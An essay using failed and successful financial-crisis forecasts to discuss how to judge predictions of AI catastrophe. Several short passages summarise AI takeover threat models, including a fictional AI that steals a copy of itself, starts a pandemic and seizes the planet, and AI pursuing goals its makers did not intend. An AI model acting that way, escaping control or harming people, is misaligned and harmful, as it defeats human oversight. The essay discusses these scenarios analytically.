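# What failed financial doom forecasts teach about judging predictions of AI catastrophe

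## What was predicted after 2008, and what is predicted about AI

After the financial crisis of 2008, many economists, investors and commentators predicted that the United States would suffer inflation like that of the 1970s or far higher, a collapse of the dollar, a second crash or a long depression. For more than a decade, most of this did not happen, though some warnings from before 2008, about house prices and the banks, had come true. A number of researchers and writers now predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster far larger than any financial crisis, possibly the death of everyone on Earth. Critics often reply that people have always predicted doom and it rarely comes. The AI predictions can't be checked against the outcome yet, but most of the financial ones can, so they are useful for working out how to judge a prediction of disaster before its outcome is known.

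### The crisis and the new money

US house prices peaked in mid-2006 and fell by about 30% over the next three years. Banks and investors held vast amounts of debt that depended on American mortgages, so when borrowers stopped paying, losses spread through the financial system and lenders stopped trusting one another. The crisis worsened sharply in mid-September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the government rescued the insurer AIG. Rich reports in *The Great Recession* that US output fell by 4.3%, the most since the Second World War, unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, and the S&P 500 index of large companies' shares fell by 57% in seventeen months.

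The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, usually fights a recession by lowering the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. By December 2008 it had cut that rate from 5.25% to almost zero and could not cut it further. It then turned to quantitative easing (QE), buying bonds with newly created money to push down longer-term interest rates. In the first round the Fed bought about $1.75 trillion of mortgage bonds and other debt. A second round of $600 billion followed in 2010–11, and a third began in September 2012.

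When the Fed buys a bond under QE, it pays by adding to the account that the seller's bank keeps at the Fed, so QE does not directly put banknotes into circulation. Economists call the balances in these accounts reserves, and reserves plus currency make up the monetary base. In *More Money*, Gavin (2009) put the base at about $890 billion in mid-September 2008 and $1.74 trillion at the end of December. Emergency loans and purchases of private debt caused that first doubling, and QE kept the base growing afterwards. By August 2014 the base was $4.08 trillion (Federal Reserve, 2015), more than four times its size before Lehman failed, and over two-thirds of it was reserves.

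This alarmed people because prices ought to rise if a central bank creates much more money and the economy does not produce much more to buy. Gavin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, wrote that a jump of this kind would normally come with a sharp acceleration of inflation. The usual measure of US inflation is the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the average change in the prices that urban consumers pay for a representative basket of goods and services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* overview.

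### Five predictions

Most of the predictions were of five kinds, and the table below has one example of each. Two are from New York Times columns by economists: Allan Meltzer's *Why the Federal Reserve must start to demonstrate the kind of courage* and Paul Krugman's *The Third Depression*. Peter Schiff, a broker who had become famous for foreseeing the mortgage collapse, gave his next forecast in Fortune's *Peter Schiff* (2009). The investor Marc Faber gave his in a Bloomberg interview, which the journalism review CJR mocked in *Nut Says Moon Is Made Of Cheese, Bloomberg Reports* (2009). Green (2011), in *This Contrarian Indicator Is Ringing Like A Fire Alarm*, quoted a new book by Harry Dent, a popular economics author.

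| Date | Kind | Who | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Dollar collapse | Schiff | A steadily weakening dollar, with rampant inflation and a recession of several years |
| May 2009 | 1970s-style inflation | Meltzer | A possible repeat of the 1970s if the president and the Fed stay on their current path |
| May 2009 | Hyperinflation | Faber | Price rises close to those of Zimbabwe, "100 percent sure" |
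| June 2010 | Renewed depression | Krugman | The early stages of a third depression, after those that began in 1873 and 1929 |
| 2011 | Second crash | Dent | The Dow Jones share index down to between 3,300 and 5,600 by the end of 2013, or 2014 at the latest |

Arthur Laffer, once an adviser to Ronald Reagan, also forecast rapidly rising prices in a June 2009 column, which *Wildly Wrong About Interest Rates, Jobs & Inflation* revisited ten years later. In 2010, a group of economists and investors warned of inflation in an open letter to the Fed.

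Meltzer and Krugman, though, feared opposite things. Krugman complained that governments were "obsessing about inflation when the real threat is deflation", a general fall in prices. In early 2009, Gavin had the impression that more people were worried about deflation than about a sudden rebound of inflation. So economists did not all predict runaway prices.

Hahn's *Does lightning strike twice?* reports a talk in which Schiff put the dollar forecast more strongly. He said the dollar would very likely lose its place as the world's reserve currency, the one that foreign central banks mainly hold, and that this would happen soon and very suddenly. The dollar is still the world's reserve currency. Dent's crash did not come either, and the Dow never fell close to 5,600.

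Krugman's prediction is harder to judge because he had written that depressions include periods of growth, and that this one would probably resemble the long slump after 1873 more than the Great Depression. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) reports that the US economy expanded for 128 months from June 2009 to February 2020, the longest expansion in a record that goes back to 1854. The recovery was slow, and Rich, writing in November 2013, put unemployment at 7.3%. But the economy did not relapse as it had after periods of growth in both earlier depressions. The next recession came more than ten years later, with a pandemic.

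### What happened to prices

The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* gives the official figures as changes in the annual average of the CPI.

| Year | Inflation | Year | Inflation | Year | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.4% | 2014 | 1.6% | 2019 | 1.8% |
| 2010 | 1.6% | 2015 | 0.1% | 2020 | 1.2% |
| 2011 | 3.2% | 2016 | 1.3% | 2021 | 4.7% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | 2017 | 2.1% | 2022 | 8.0% |
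| 2013 | 1.5% | 2018 | 2.4% | 2023 | 4.1% |

For twelve years inflation never went above 3.2%. The same index shows how far this was from the 1970s. A basket of goods that cost $100 in 1969 cost $198 in 1979, whereas one that cost $100 in 2009 cost $119 in 2019. Meltzer had only said that the 1970s could return if policy did not change, but the Fed went on to more than double the monetary base again, so the condition does not give him much shelter. (Most of the new money stayed in the banks' accounts at the Fed, which is a large part of why prices stayed calm.)

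Inflation did rise later, reaching 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the highest since 1981, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Between 2020 and 2023 consumer prices went up by nearly 18%, about as much as in the decade before. This is a weak defence of the 2009 warnings as correct but early. Laffer had said four or five years, so he was wrong about the timing. Even for those who gave no date, twelve years left plenty of time for new causes to arise, and the pandemic was an obvious candidate. The surge doesn't help Faber at all, because he had compared America's future inflation to Zimbabwe's, which had last stood at 231 million percent when Bloomberg ran the interview.

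### What forecasters of AI catastrophe claim

"AI catastrophe" here means that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People who predict it make different claims.

The starkest prediction about AI is that extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds a superhuman system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if someone builds such a system with anything like present methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Companies train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can tell how a system will behave by looking at the billions of numbers that training produces. Training a system to succeed also trains it to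 act as though it has goals, and those goals will probably differ from the ones its makers intended. A system that can outthink all of humanity would then win any conflict with humans.

This claim is conditional and has no date. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that someone will build superhuman AI unless governments stop it, but they say little about when. Kraus thinks they leave three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers want (alignment), whether an AI with the wrong goals would beat humanity, and what people will do in the years before such a system exists.

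Other forecasters give a probability and a deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. In conversation, people more often give only a number, their "p(doom)", with no date or exact outcome. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, with no deadline other than the end of Roose's life.

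Some predictions of AI catastrophe are written as stories. *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes the following years step by step, with dates, and in one of its two endings AI kills off humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story without dates about an AI named Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the planet with power plants.

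The mildest claim is that the danger should be taken seriously. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability or date.

### Forecasts, warnings and scenarios

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, by some date. A warning is a statement that a harm is likely enough to justify acting now. A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go, not necessarily the most likely one. Dent made a complete forecast, with a number and a deadline, but Faber's had no deadline. The 2023 statement is a warning. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so pointing out that some month in it went differently is a fairly weak objection.

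A warning can be sound even if the harm never comes. Suppose a river floods a town about one year in ten, and sandbags are cheap. Someone who tells the town to fill sandbags every spring is giving good advice, even though about nine in ten of those warnings will be false alarms, meaning that the event warned of does not come. The opposite error, an event that comes without a warning, is a miss. False alarms count much less against someone who recommends sandbags every spring than against someone who announces every spring that a flood is certain.

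Meltzer's column was closer to a warning than a forecast, so the low inflation of the 2010s does not refute it by itself. The warning was sound if high inflation was likely enough in May 2009 to justify tighter money while unemployment was rising toward 10%. It probably was not, but showing that takes an argument about 2009 as well as the table of prices. Faber was "100 percent sure" of his forecast, so the table is enough to refute it.

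### Who collects the failures

Much of what people remember of the post-2008 predictions comes from lists compiled afterwards to make a point. *Some Things That Didn't Happen*, a February 2026 post on an investing blog, lists about twenty predictions that failed, including a double-dip recession, hyperinflation, the Dow at 3,000 and a repeat of the 1987 crash. The blogger is open about wanting readers to stay invested for the long run, expects more scary headlines about AI in the coming years, and concludes that sensational predictions rarely come true.

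That may well be right, but the list can't establish it, because the blogger looked for predictions that had failed. The twenty failures could be out of twenty-one predictions or out of sixty. To find the failure rate, someone would have to collect all the predictions of disaster from some period, whether or not they came true, and preferably before the outcomes were known. The period matters too, since this list covers roughly the past fifteen years and so leaves out the people who warned about mortgages before 2008.

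A list of failed optimistic forecasts is just as easy to make, and a reader who saw only that list would come to distrust optimists. Daniel (2023), in *The 'everything bubble' has popped and the experts on Wall Street*, collected hopeful predictions from the years of cheap money. The investor Tim Draper had said Bitcoin would reach $250,000 by the end of 2022, but it finished that year just above $16,500. Investment banks had expected the S&P 500 to gain about 1% in 2022, but it fell by roughly 20%.

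News editors do some of the selecting before anyone compiles a list of forecasts, and nobody compiles lists of the calmer ones. Bloomberg put Faber's comparison with Zimbabwe in its headline. CJR pointed out that the same article went on to quote calmer analysts, and that it didn't mention until the last paragraph that Faber was buying gold, a traditional protection against inflation.

The five predictions in the first table show how a forecast of disaster can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts do. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay about the many times people have expected technology to destroy civilization, argues that the number of such predictions suggests a common pattern in how they spread. It also acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

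## What the warnings before 2008 had in common

Failed forecasts can show what makes a warning worth believing only if we compare them with sound warnings. There were some before 2008. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) names twelve people who had publicly forecast that falling house prices would lead to a recession. Many officials thought there had been no such warnings. Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in December 2008 that he did not know anyone who had predicted the course of events.

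### Twelve forecasts with reasons and dates

Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, worried about the "stopped clock syndrome". A stopped clock is right twice a day, and when a great many commentators are guessing, some of them will have predicted almost anything. People repeat the lucky guesses afterwards and forget the rest. But lucky guessers get there by all sorts of reasoning, so Bezemer argued that luck becomes a worse explanation if the people who were right turn out to share a theory. He included an analyst only if the case met four criteria:

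- The analyst gave some account of the reasoning behind the forecast.
- The forecast went beyond house prices and explained how their fall would cause a recession.
- The analyst's own forecast was on the public record, so that nobody had to take a later claim on trust.
- The forecast had some timing attached.

These criteria ruled out some well-known names. John Talbott, a former investment banker, had written two books about the housing bubble but only hinted at the wider damage. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued in 2005 that perverse incentives in deregulated financial markets endangered the economy, but did not say when trouble might come.

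| Analyst | Position | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker | US think-tank economist | Plunging housing investment will probably cause a recession | 2006 |
| Wynne Godley | Economist, Levy Economics Institute | Slower growth of household debt will bring years of weak growth, starting before 2010 | 2006 |
| Fred Harrison | UK commentator | Property prices will turn in late 2007 or early 2008 | 2005 |
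| Michael Hudson | US professor | Debt will drag the economy into stagnation like Japan's, or worse | 2006 |
| Eric Janszen | US investor | The US will enter a recession within years | 2006 |
| Steve Keen | Australian economist | Australia will be in recession long before its debt stops rising | 2006 |
| Jakob Brøchner Madsen and Jens Kjaer Sørensen | Danish professor and his student | Bursting housing bubbles will hurt the world economy and may cause a recession | 2005–06 |
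| Kurt Richebächer | Newsletter writer, former bank economist | The housing bubble will implode and cause a long, deep recession | 2001 |
| Nouriel Roubini | US professor | House prices will fall by at least 30% in three years, enough to cause a recession | 2005–06 |
| Peter Schiff | US broker | A financial crisis is coming | 2006 |
| Robert Shiller | US professor | There is a significant risk of defaults, trouble in financial markets and a recession | 2006 |

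Some of these were good forecasts. Roubini got the size of the fall in house prices about right, though it began a year later than he expected. In August 2006, within weeks of the first falls, he wrote that the slump was by itself "enough to trigger a US recession". That same month, Shiller wrote of "a possible recession sooner than most of us expected". In November 2006, Baker predicted that the economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007. It grew by about 2%, but the recession did begin that December.

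### Keeping accounts of debt

According to Bezemer, all twelve paid attention to the debt behind rising wealth. When banks lend more and more to home buyers, house prices rise and owners feel richer, so they borrow and spend more. The interest still has to come out of wages and profits, which are growing more slowly than the debt. Official forecasting models mostly left this out. One that US policymakers used had roughly 600 variables but none for credit flows or debts, so it could not have shown a debt crisis building up.

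Godley worked this out most fully. His starting point was that when one part of the economy spends more than it receives, some other part must be receiving more than it spends. Call national output Y, taxes less transfers T, private spending PX, government spending G and the country's balance with the rest of the world BP. Then:

(Y − T − PX) = (G − T) + BP

What households and firms have left after all their spending always equals the government's deficit plus the country's surplus with foreigners. In *As The Implosion Begins . . .?*, Godley and Izurieta (2001) used this identity to check an official projection that the economy would grow by about 3% a year while the government ran a surplus of about 1.8% of output. They estimated that such growth would push the deficit with foreigners to about 6% of output by 2006. Households and firms would then have to overspend their income by nearly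 8% of output and borrow the difference, which Godley and Izurieta considered "entirely out of the question".

Godley and Zezza (2006), in *Debt and Lending*, added that even a small fall in debt would be enough to do harm. A household that earns $100 and borrows another $15 each year can spend $115. If it stops borrowing, its spending drops to $100, even though its debt hasn't fallen. By their figures, if the whole private sector's debt levelled off and then dipped slightly relative to income, new lending would shrink from 15% of income in 2005 to 5% in 2010. They judged that three of their four scenarios implied "sustained growth recessions", long periods in which the economy grows too slowly.

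But even the gloomiest scenario had the economy growing by 1.4% a year on average, and no scenario included a banking collapse. The accounts could hardly have shown one, because they treated households, firms and banks as a single private sector, so what one bank owed another cancelled out.

### Problems with the list of twelve

Bezemer's study included only successful predictions, a flaw similar to that of the blogger's list, which included only failed ones. He did not count people who used the accounting method and warned of recessions that never came, or who used it and saw nothing wrong. The four criteria don't solve this, because a pessimist who publishes a well-reasoned warning every year will meet all of them in the year a recession arrives. Since Bezemer's study, economists have counted how often credit booms end in crises, which is closer to a fair test.

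Godley himself, for example, wrote with Izurieta in 2001 that the "implosion" had begun. The United States did have a short recession that year. But they also projected that unemployment would be between 7.4% and 9.0% in 2006 in the three scenarios they found plausible, and it was only about 5% when the great recession started at the end of 2007. Their projections assumed no change in policy, and Godley and Zezza later explained that a huge loosening of the government's budget had headed off the slump. That is a fair defence, since Godley had called for such a loosening. Godley and Zezza also pointed to a new fall in private saving, but this is a weaker defence, because another borrowing boom was roughly what the 2001 paper had ruled out.

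Richebächer's forecast was early too. In September 2001 he wrote that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", "plunging the U.S. economy into a protracted, deep recession". House prices rose for almost five more years, and the recession didn't begin for more than six. "The foreseeable future" seems too vague to count as timing, given that Rajan failed for not giving any.

Being early also makes the next warning less likely to be believed. *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (Gerardi, Foote and Willen, 2010) reviews what economists wrote about house prices during the boom. Most who studied the question declined to say whether there was a bubble. The few who argued forcefully that there was one often did so years before the peak and lost credibility. Baker, for instance, wrote in 2002 that a bubble was the only plausible explanation for the rise in prices.

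Some pessimists were right for the wrong reasons. Paul Krugman argued that coastal areas were the most prone to bubbles because building there is difficult. Gerardi and colleagues point out that the market looked most like a bubble in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which have plenty of land to build on.

Keen should probably come off the list. He wrote in December 2006 that the Australian economy might already be in recession. Australian output did not shrink in 2009, and a later IMF study of recessions lists none for Australia. Keen seemed to have been right when Bezemer finished his study in June 2009, because Australia's central bank then expected output to shrink that year. In the blog post *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession*, Fabius Maximus asked for evidence that Keen had predicted the crisis, and Keen replied with links. Fabius Maximus found general warnings about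 debt from before the crash, like those many people had given, and more specific statements only from after it had started.

These forecasters also had less theory in common than it first appears. They all worried about debt, but so did many people who were wrong. Only Godley, Hudson and Keen had explicit accounting models. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices, and Shiller on the psychology of crowds. Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the Austrian School, whose economists stress saving and production and distrust growth based on cheap credit.

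Schiff's success with mortgages was evidence that he understood mortgages, but not much evidence that he understood money and prices. He had long told clients to get out of the dollar and into precious metals and foreign shares, as Fortune reported. When the crisis came, frightened investors bought dollars and the currency soared. Institutional Economics' *Right Forecast, Wrong Trade* quotes the Wall Street Journal's verdict that his predictions about the dollar and foreign shares were "well off the mark". He remained pessimistic about the dollar, and in 2009 he was saying that Washington's rescue measures were debasing it, according to Time (2009). That belief lay behind his forecast of rampant inflation.

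### The crisis that many economists expected

The historian Adam Tooze argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* that a large group of influential mainstream economists predicted a different crisis from the one that happened in 2008. The United States was importing far more than it exported, and China and other countries were lending it the difference by buying US government bonds. These economists feared that the lenders would one day sell the bonds, causing the dollar to crash and US interest rates and inflation to rise sharply.

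In late 2004 Roubini and Brad Setser, another economist, wrote that the strains could crack this arrangement within three to four years. Setser recalled in *The end of Bretton Woods 2?* that he had said in 2005 that a collapse was likely before 2008 and almost certain before 2010. Roubini predicted the wrong crisis at first, but got more or less the right one after he turned his attention to housing.

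*How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018), Prospect's review of Tooze's book *Crashed*, calls what happened "almost the polar opposite" of what had been predicted. China did not sell. Banks in America and Europe stopped lending to one another, investors wanted the safety of US government bonds, the dollar rose and interest rates fell. International economists had been watching trade balances between countries, which did not show the lending between Wall Street and the City of London.

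The forecasters were right to be alarmed, but it matters that they had the wrong crisis, because people's response to a warning depends on the mechanism it describes. Someone who fears a run on the dollar will want a smaller budget deficit, a stronger Chinese currency and good relations with Beijing. When Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary, he made China his top priority and set up a new cabinet-level dialogue with it, according to VoxEU. These measures don't make banks safer. In *Clueless DeLong Was Clueless About What Was Coming in 2007 and 2008*, DeLong listed in November 2008 what he had failed to expect. Banks had kept mortgage risks they were supposed to sell, they had borrowed even more heavily than he had thought possible, and they had no plans for raising new capital in a crisis. Bank supervisors could have looked into all three, but a warning about China gave them no reason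 to.

A warning about AI could go wrong in the same way. If governments prepared for a system that steals a copy of itself, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, but people instead lost control by handing over one decision after another to AI, much of the preparation would be useless even though the alarm was justified.

The economists who warned of a dollar crisis have some defenses. Tooze accepts that their warnings may be why officials managed the Chinese risk so carefully, which would mean the crisis was avoided partly because people had predicted it. Setser argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The (almost) dollar crisis of 2007* that the crisis very nearly happened. Private foreign investors went from buying about $200 billion a year of long-term US assets, net, to selling $350 billion, and only record purchases by foreign governments filled the gap. Obstfeld and Rogoff's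 *Global Imbalances and the Financial Crisis* adds that easy borrowing from abroad let the United States put off hard choices, so the trade deficit and the banking crisis had causes in common. Cheap foreign money probably did feed the mortgage boom, but Setser himself concedes that the financing failed first in New York and London, not in Beijing.

Finding a flaw in the mechanism that pessimists propose is not enough to show that the danger is small, because the harm can come about in another way. In early November, a column in the Taipei Times (2007) correctly judged that a crash caused by investors dumping dollars was "becoming less likely with each passing day". The column also said that a recession was not an overwhelming probability, but one began the next month.

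### How often the consensus misses a recession

People who distrust predictions of doom usually rely on the average view of professional forecasters instead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), the IMF study that lists no recession for Australia, tested that average in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. By that definition, there were 153 recession years and 1,153 other years. The table shows the average private forecast at four dates.

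| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 69 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 35 | 33 |

In April of the year before each recession, forecasters missed 148 out of 153. Even in October of the recession year, when the slump was well under way or mostly over, they missed 35. The IMF's forecasts were about as bad. In January 2008, the average forecast for the United States in 2009 was growth of about 3%, but output fell by about 3%.

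This is partly because each forecaster gives a single figure for growth, and someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of recession will normally still write down a positive number. The misses therefore don't prove that forecasters thought a recession was impossible, but they do mean that a positive growth forecast is very little reassurance.

An and colleagues suggest several reasons why forecasters underestimate recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, or revise their views too slowly. They may also lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by rightly predicting one. Optimism alone doesn't seem to explain the errors, because the same forecasters also underestimated booms.

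How often forecasters are right is a poor measure of how well they predict recessions. The April forecasts correctly predicted recession or growth in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88%. Someone who always predicted growth would have been right slightly more often, in 1,153 cases, but would have missed all 153 recessions.

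## Writing a forecast down so that it can turn out false

An and colleagues could count misses and false alarms because every forecast they studied was a growth figure for a named country and year. Most of the warnings about the Fed's new money cannot be scored this way, because the people who gave them did not say how much inflation they expected or by when. A forecast is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Whether one exists depends largely on the forecast's wording, and after the crisis several people expressed nearly the same fear in very different words.

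### Three statements of one fear

In *Get Ready for Inflation and Higher Interest Rates*, Arthur Laffer (2009) made a fairly definite forecast of "rapidly rising prices" and far higher interest rates within four or five years. He thought the damage to output and jobs would resemble that of the late 1970s, and that the Fed's actions were potentially far more inflationary than the policies of that decade, when inflation peaked in the low double digits. Banks had to hold a certain amount of reserves for each dollar of deposits, and the Fed had just given them far more than they needed. Laffer expected banks to keep lending until deposits had grown enough to require all of those reserves, which would put more money into people's hands. He wanted the Fed to shrink the monetary base but doubted that it would. It didn't, so a change of policy can't explain why his forecast failed.

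Robert Murphy, an economist of the Austrian School, wrote in the same month that he expected inflation of 20% or more. That December the economist Bryan Caplan challenged him to a bet (Caplan 2009). If the CPI rose by at least 10% over any twelve months before January 2016, Caplan would pay Murphy $100 at once. Otherwise Murphy would pay Caplan $100. Another economist, David Henderson, also bet against Murphy, staking $500 on the same 10% threshold with a deadline of January 2013 (Henderson 2009).

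In November 2010, as the Federal Reserve was starting its second round of bond purchases, 23 people, including well-known economists, fund managers and writers, signed an open letter asking its chairman, Ben Bernanke, to discontinue the purchases. They said the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" (e21, *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, 2010), but did not give a rate of inflation, a date or a probability.

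| Statement | Measure | Size | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laffer's column, June 2009 | "Rapidly rising prices" | Like the 1970s, or worse | Four or five years | None |
| Murphy's bets, December 2009 | CPI, all items | At least 10% in twelve months | Until January 2013 and January 2016 | Over 50%, since he bet at even odds |
| Open letter, November 2010 | None | None | None | "Risk" |

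Only Murphy's bets had a full resolution criterion, meaning the measure, threshold and date that settle whether a forecast came true. Murphy asked Caplan to confirm that they meant the CPI for all items and not "core" inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Readers pointed out that Murphy would collect his winnings in dollars that had lost value, and he replied that he knew this and would at least get them early. He also distrusted the government's method of calculating the CPI, but he accepted it for the bet because he thought inflation would be too high for officials to hide, so he could not blame the index later.

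Henderson, who had a similar bet with someone else, noticed that neither bet covered price controls. President Nixon had imposed wage and price controls on the whole economy in August 1971. If a president did so again, the index might stay below 10% only because higher prices were illegal. Henderson and his opponent failed to agree on what should happen then, and decided to trust each other to be reasonable.

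### What Murphy and Laffer learned

Murphy had a good reason for betting, which he explained in *Chapman Should Re-Read Sumner* (Murphy, 2012). Nobody could falsify a warning that something bad was coming if he simply repeated it for years, whereas a deadline forced him to keep checking. In *Update on My Inflation Bets*, Murphy (2011) had already admitted that events were not following his timetable. He was still confident of beating Caplan but was getting worried about his bet with Henderson, and he attributed this to the crisis in Europe, which was driving people into dollars.

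By the end of 2012 Murphy had effectively lost to Henderson. "I screwed up," he wrote in *Murphy Inflation Smackdown* (Murphy, 2012). A few days later, in *Learning From Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman* (Murphy, 2013), he tried to work out why. He had known that banks held large reserves, but he had expected other investors to decide soon that the Fed was only buying time and rush to get out of the dollar. He still wanted to abolish the Fed, but abolishing the federal tax agency now seemed more urgent to him.

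Murphy paid Caplan in January 2016. Caplan (2016) reported in *I Win My Inflation Bet with Robert Murphy* that prices had risen by 9.5% in total since January 2010, which was less in almost six years than Murphy had expected in one. Murphy would still have lost if the deadline had been the end of 2022, because inflation stayed below 10% even during that year's surge.

It is less clear what the loss proved about Murphy's wider views. His critics treated it as a defeat for Austrian economics. He replied that the Austrian theory of booms and busts is about cheap credit drawing investment into the wrong projects, and doesn't depend on consumer prices. This seems fair, but it also means that high inflation would have done little to support the theory. The bet was a much better test of the two men's beliefs about how much money people and banks would want to hold than of their politics. Henderson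 is about as keen on free markets as Murphy, and Henderson (2012) quotes another Austrian economist, Steve Horwitz, who thought the demand for money was their real disagreement.

After his dated forecast failed, Murphy went back to making one without a date. In a 2014 symposium for the magazine Reason, he again said that his predictions had been wrong. But in *"Reason" Symposium on Predictions of Price Inflation*, he was still confident that "a day of price inflation reckoning looms", and said he had no way of gauging when.

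Laffer had set no threshold, so he could have argued about what "rapidly" meant. Instead, in January 2014, with a few months of his five years left, he said in Business Insider's *Arthur Laffer* (2014) that when a model is this far off, "you've probably got something wrong with the model". He concluded that the monetary base did not seem to drive inflation, though he thought the spare reserves might still cause trouble one day. A precise threshold matters when the outcome is close, but it would have made no difference here, because interest rates were still close to zero and inflation was under 2%. Because Laffer had explained his reasoning, he could also tell which part had failed: the banks didn't lend as he expected.

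### What a bet leaves out

Even Murphy's bets didn't show how confident he was. A bet at even odds shows only that each side thinks it has a better than 50% chance of winning. Murphy could have been 55% sure or 99% sure, and the loss should have shaken him much more if he was 99% sure.

Caplan had looked up how much inflation investors expected. The US government sells bonds called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with the CPI. If investors expect high inflation, they pay more for TIPS relative to ordinary government bonds, so the difference gives a rough market forecast of inflation. That forecast was low for years, and Caplan (2012) thought the lesson of Murphy's loss was "Don't bet against the TIPS market." A reader pointed out that someone who really expected 10% inflation could have bet far more money in that market, on much better terms.

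Longer odds make a bet more informative. Brad DeLong bet the economist Noah Smith, at 50 to 1, that inflation would not exceed 5% over any twelve months unless the labor market was booming. Smith would gain on average if the chance was more than 1 in 51, or about 2%. In Equitable Growth's *Is U.S. at Immediate Risk of Becoming “Argentina”?* (2014), DeLong wrote that Smith should have asked for odds about ten times as long, which implies that DeLong put the chance at roughly 0.2%. Smith could expect to lose this bet and still have been sensible to take it. Most people who warn of a disaster are in his position, since they don't think it is likelier than not. (Bets on the end of the world have the further problem that nobody could collect.)

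### The signatories' replies

In October 2014, Melby, Marcinek and Burger (2014) of Bloomberg asked the letter's signers what they now thought. By then unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1% and inflation was low. Everyone who commented stood by the letter.

The University of Pennsylvania psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how experts react when their forecasts fail. For his best-known study, he collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts, according to Cato Unbound. In a radio interview with Tetlock, the investment manager Barry Ritholtz read out four of the experts' usual excuses: they were only off on the timing, an improbable event blindsided them, they were almost right, or they were wrong for the right reasons.

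Several of the signatories' replies fit this list. Geoffrey Wood, a London economist, said everything had panned out but that they should probably have been more cautious about the timing, although the letter gave no timing. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". He then predicted that core inflation would go above 2%, but said he didn't know when. The Fed was aiming for about 2%, so inflation could easily rise slightly above that without anything having gone wrong.

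Peter Wallison, of the American Enterprise Institute, said that none of them had ever seen anything like what had happened, which is close to the excuse that something improbable happened. John Taylor, a Stanford economist, argued in his blog post *Response to Email About QE and a Letter* that the weak recovery had delayed the inflation, and that the Fed's policies had contributed to that weakness. He called the risks of QE "two-sided", since it could lead to low growth or to high inflation. Either outcome would therefore support him. Strong growth with low inflation would count against him, but he did not say how strong or how low.

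James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation, "not at the checkout counter, necessarily, but on Wall Street". He was in effect claiming that the signatories were almost right, and the claim has some basis, because they had also warned that QE would "distort financial markets". But by "inflation" they had clearly meant consumer prices. In the same letter they disagreed with "the view that inflation needs to be pushed higher", and nobody at the Fed had been proposing an inflation target for share prices. If rising share prices count as inflation whenever consumer prices are stable, almost any recovery will seem to confirm the letter's forecast.

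The historian Niall Ferguson did not think the letter's warning had failed. He referred Bloomberg to a post from the year before, which said, "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date." He was right about the wording, but if low inflation can't count against the letter however long it lasts, the signatories had told Bernanke very little about what to expect.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss the letter in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. Ritholtz (2013), in *2010 Reminder*, had called it "terribly wrong" on its third anniversary. Tetlock and Gardner sympathize, but point out that the letter gave no deadline, so someone could always answer that the inflation was still coming. It also didn't specify how far prices would have to rise or the dollar to fall. In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, they call a forecast without a time frame "absurd", but add that people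 who make one are not usually being dishonest. These forecasters have a rough period in mind and assume that everyone else has the same one, but years later nobody remembers it. This probably happened with the letter, since hardly anyone who read it in 2010 would have thought the signatories were worried about 2022.

Vague forecasts deserve less credit under the same rule, even when they seem to come true. A reviewer of the book for the Cato Institute had publicly predicted that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would get into serious trouble, as they did in 2008. After reading that forecasts need clear terms, timelines and numbers, the reviewer conceded that the prediction was less impressive than it had seemed, because it had no date.

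### When a risk does not come true

Cliff Asness, a fund manager who had signed the letter, gave the best defence of it. In *The Inflation Imputation* (RealClearMarkets, 2014), he insisted that he and the other signatories had warned of a risk, not made a prediction. If the chance of an earthquake is ten times its normal level but still low, a warning is worth giving even though the earthquake probably won't come. If such warnings were ruled out, people who saw a raised risk could only keep quiet or pretend to be certain.

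Asness is right about this, but he still offered half an apology. He accepted that the signatories must have thought the risk was higher than other people did, so low inflation was some evidence against them.

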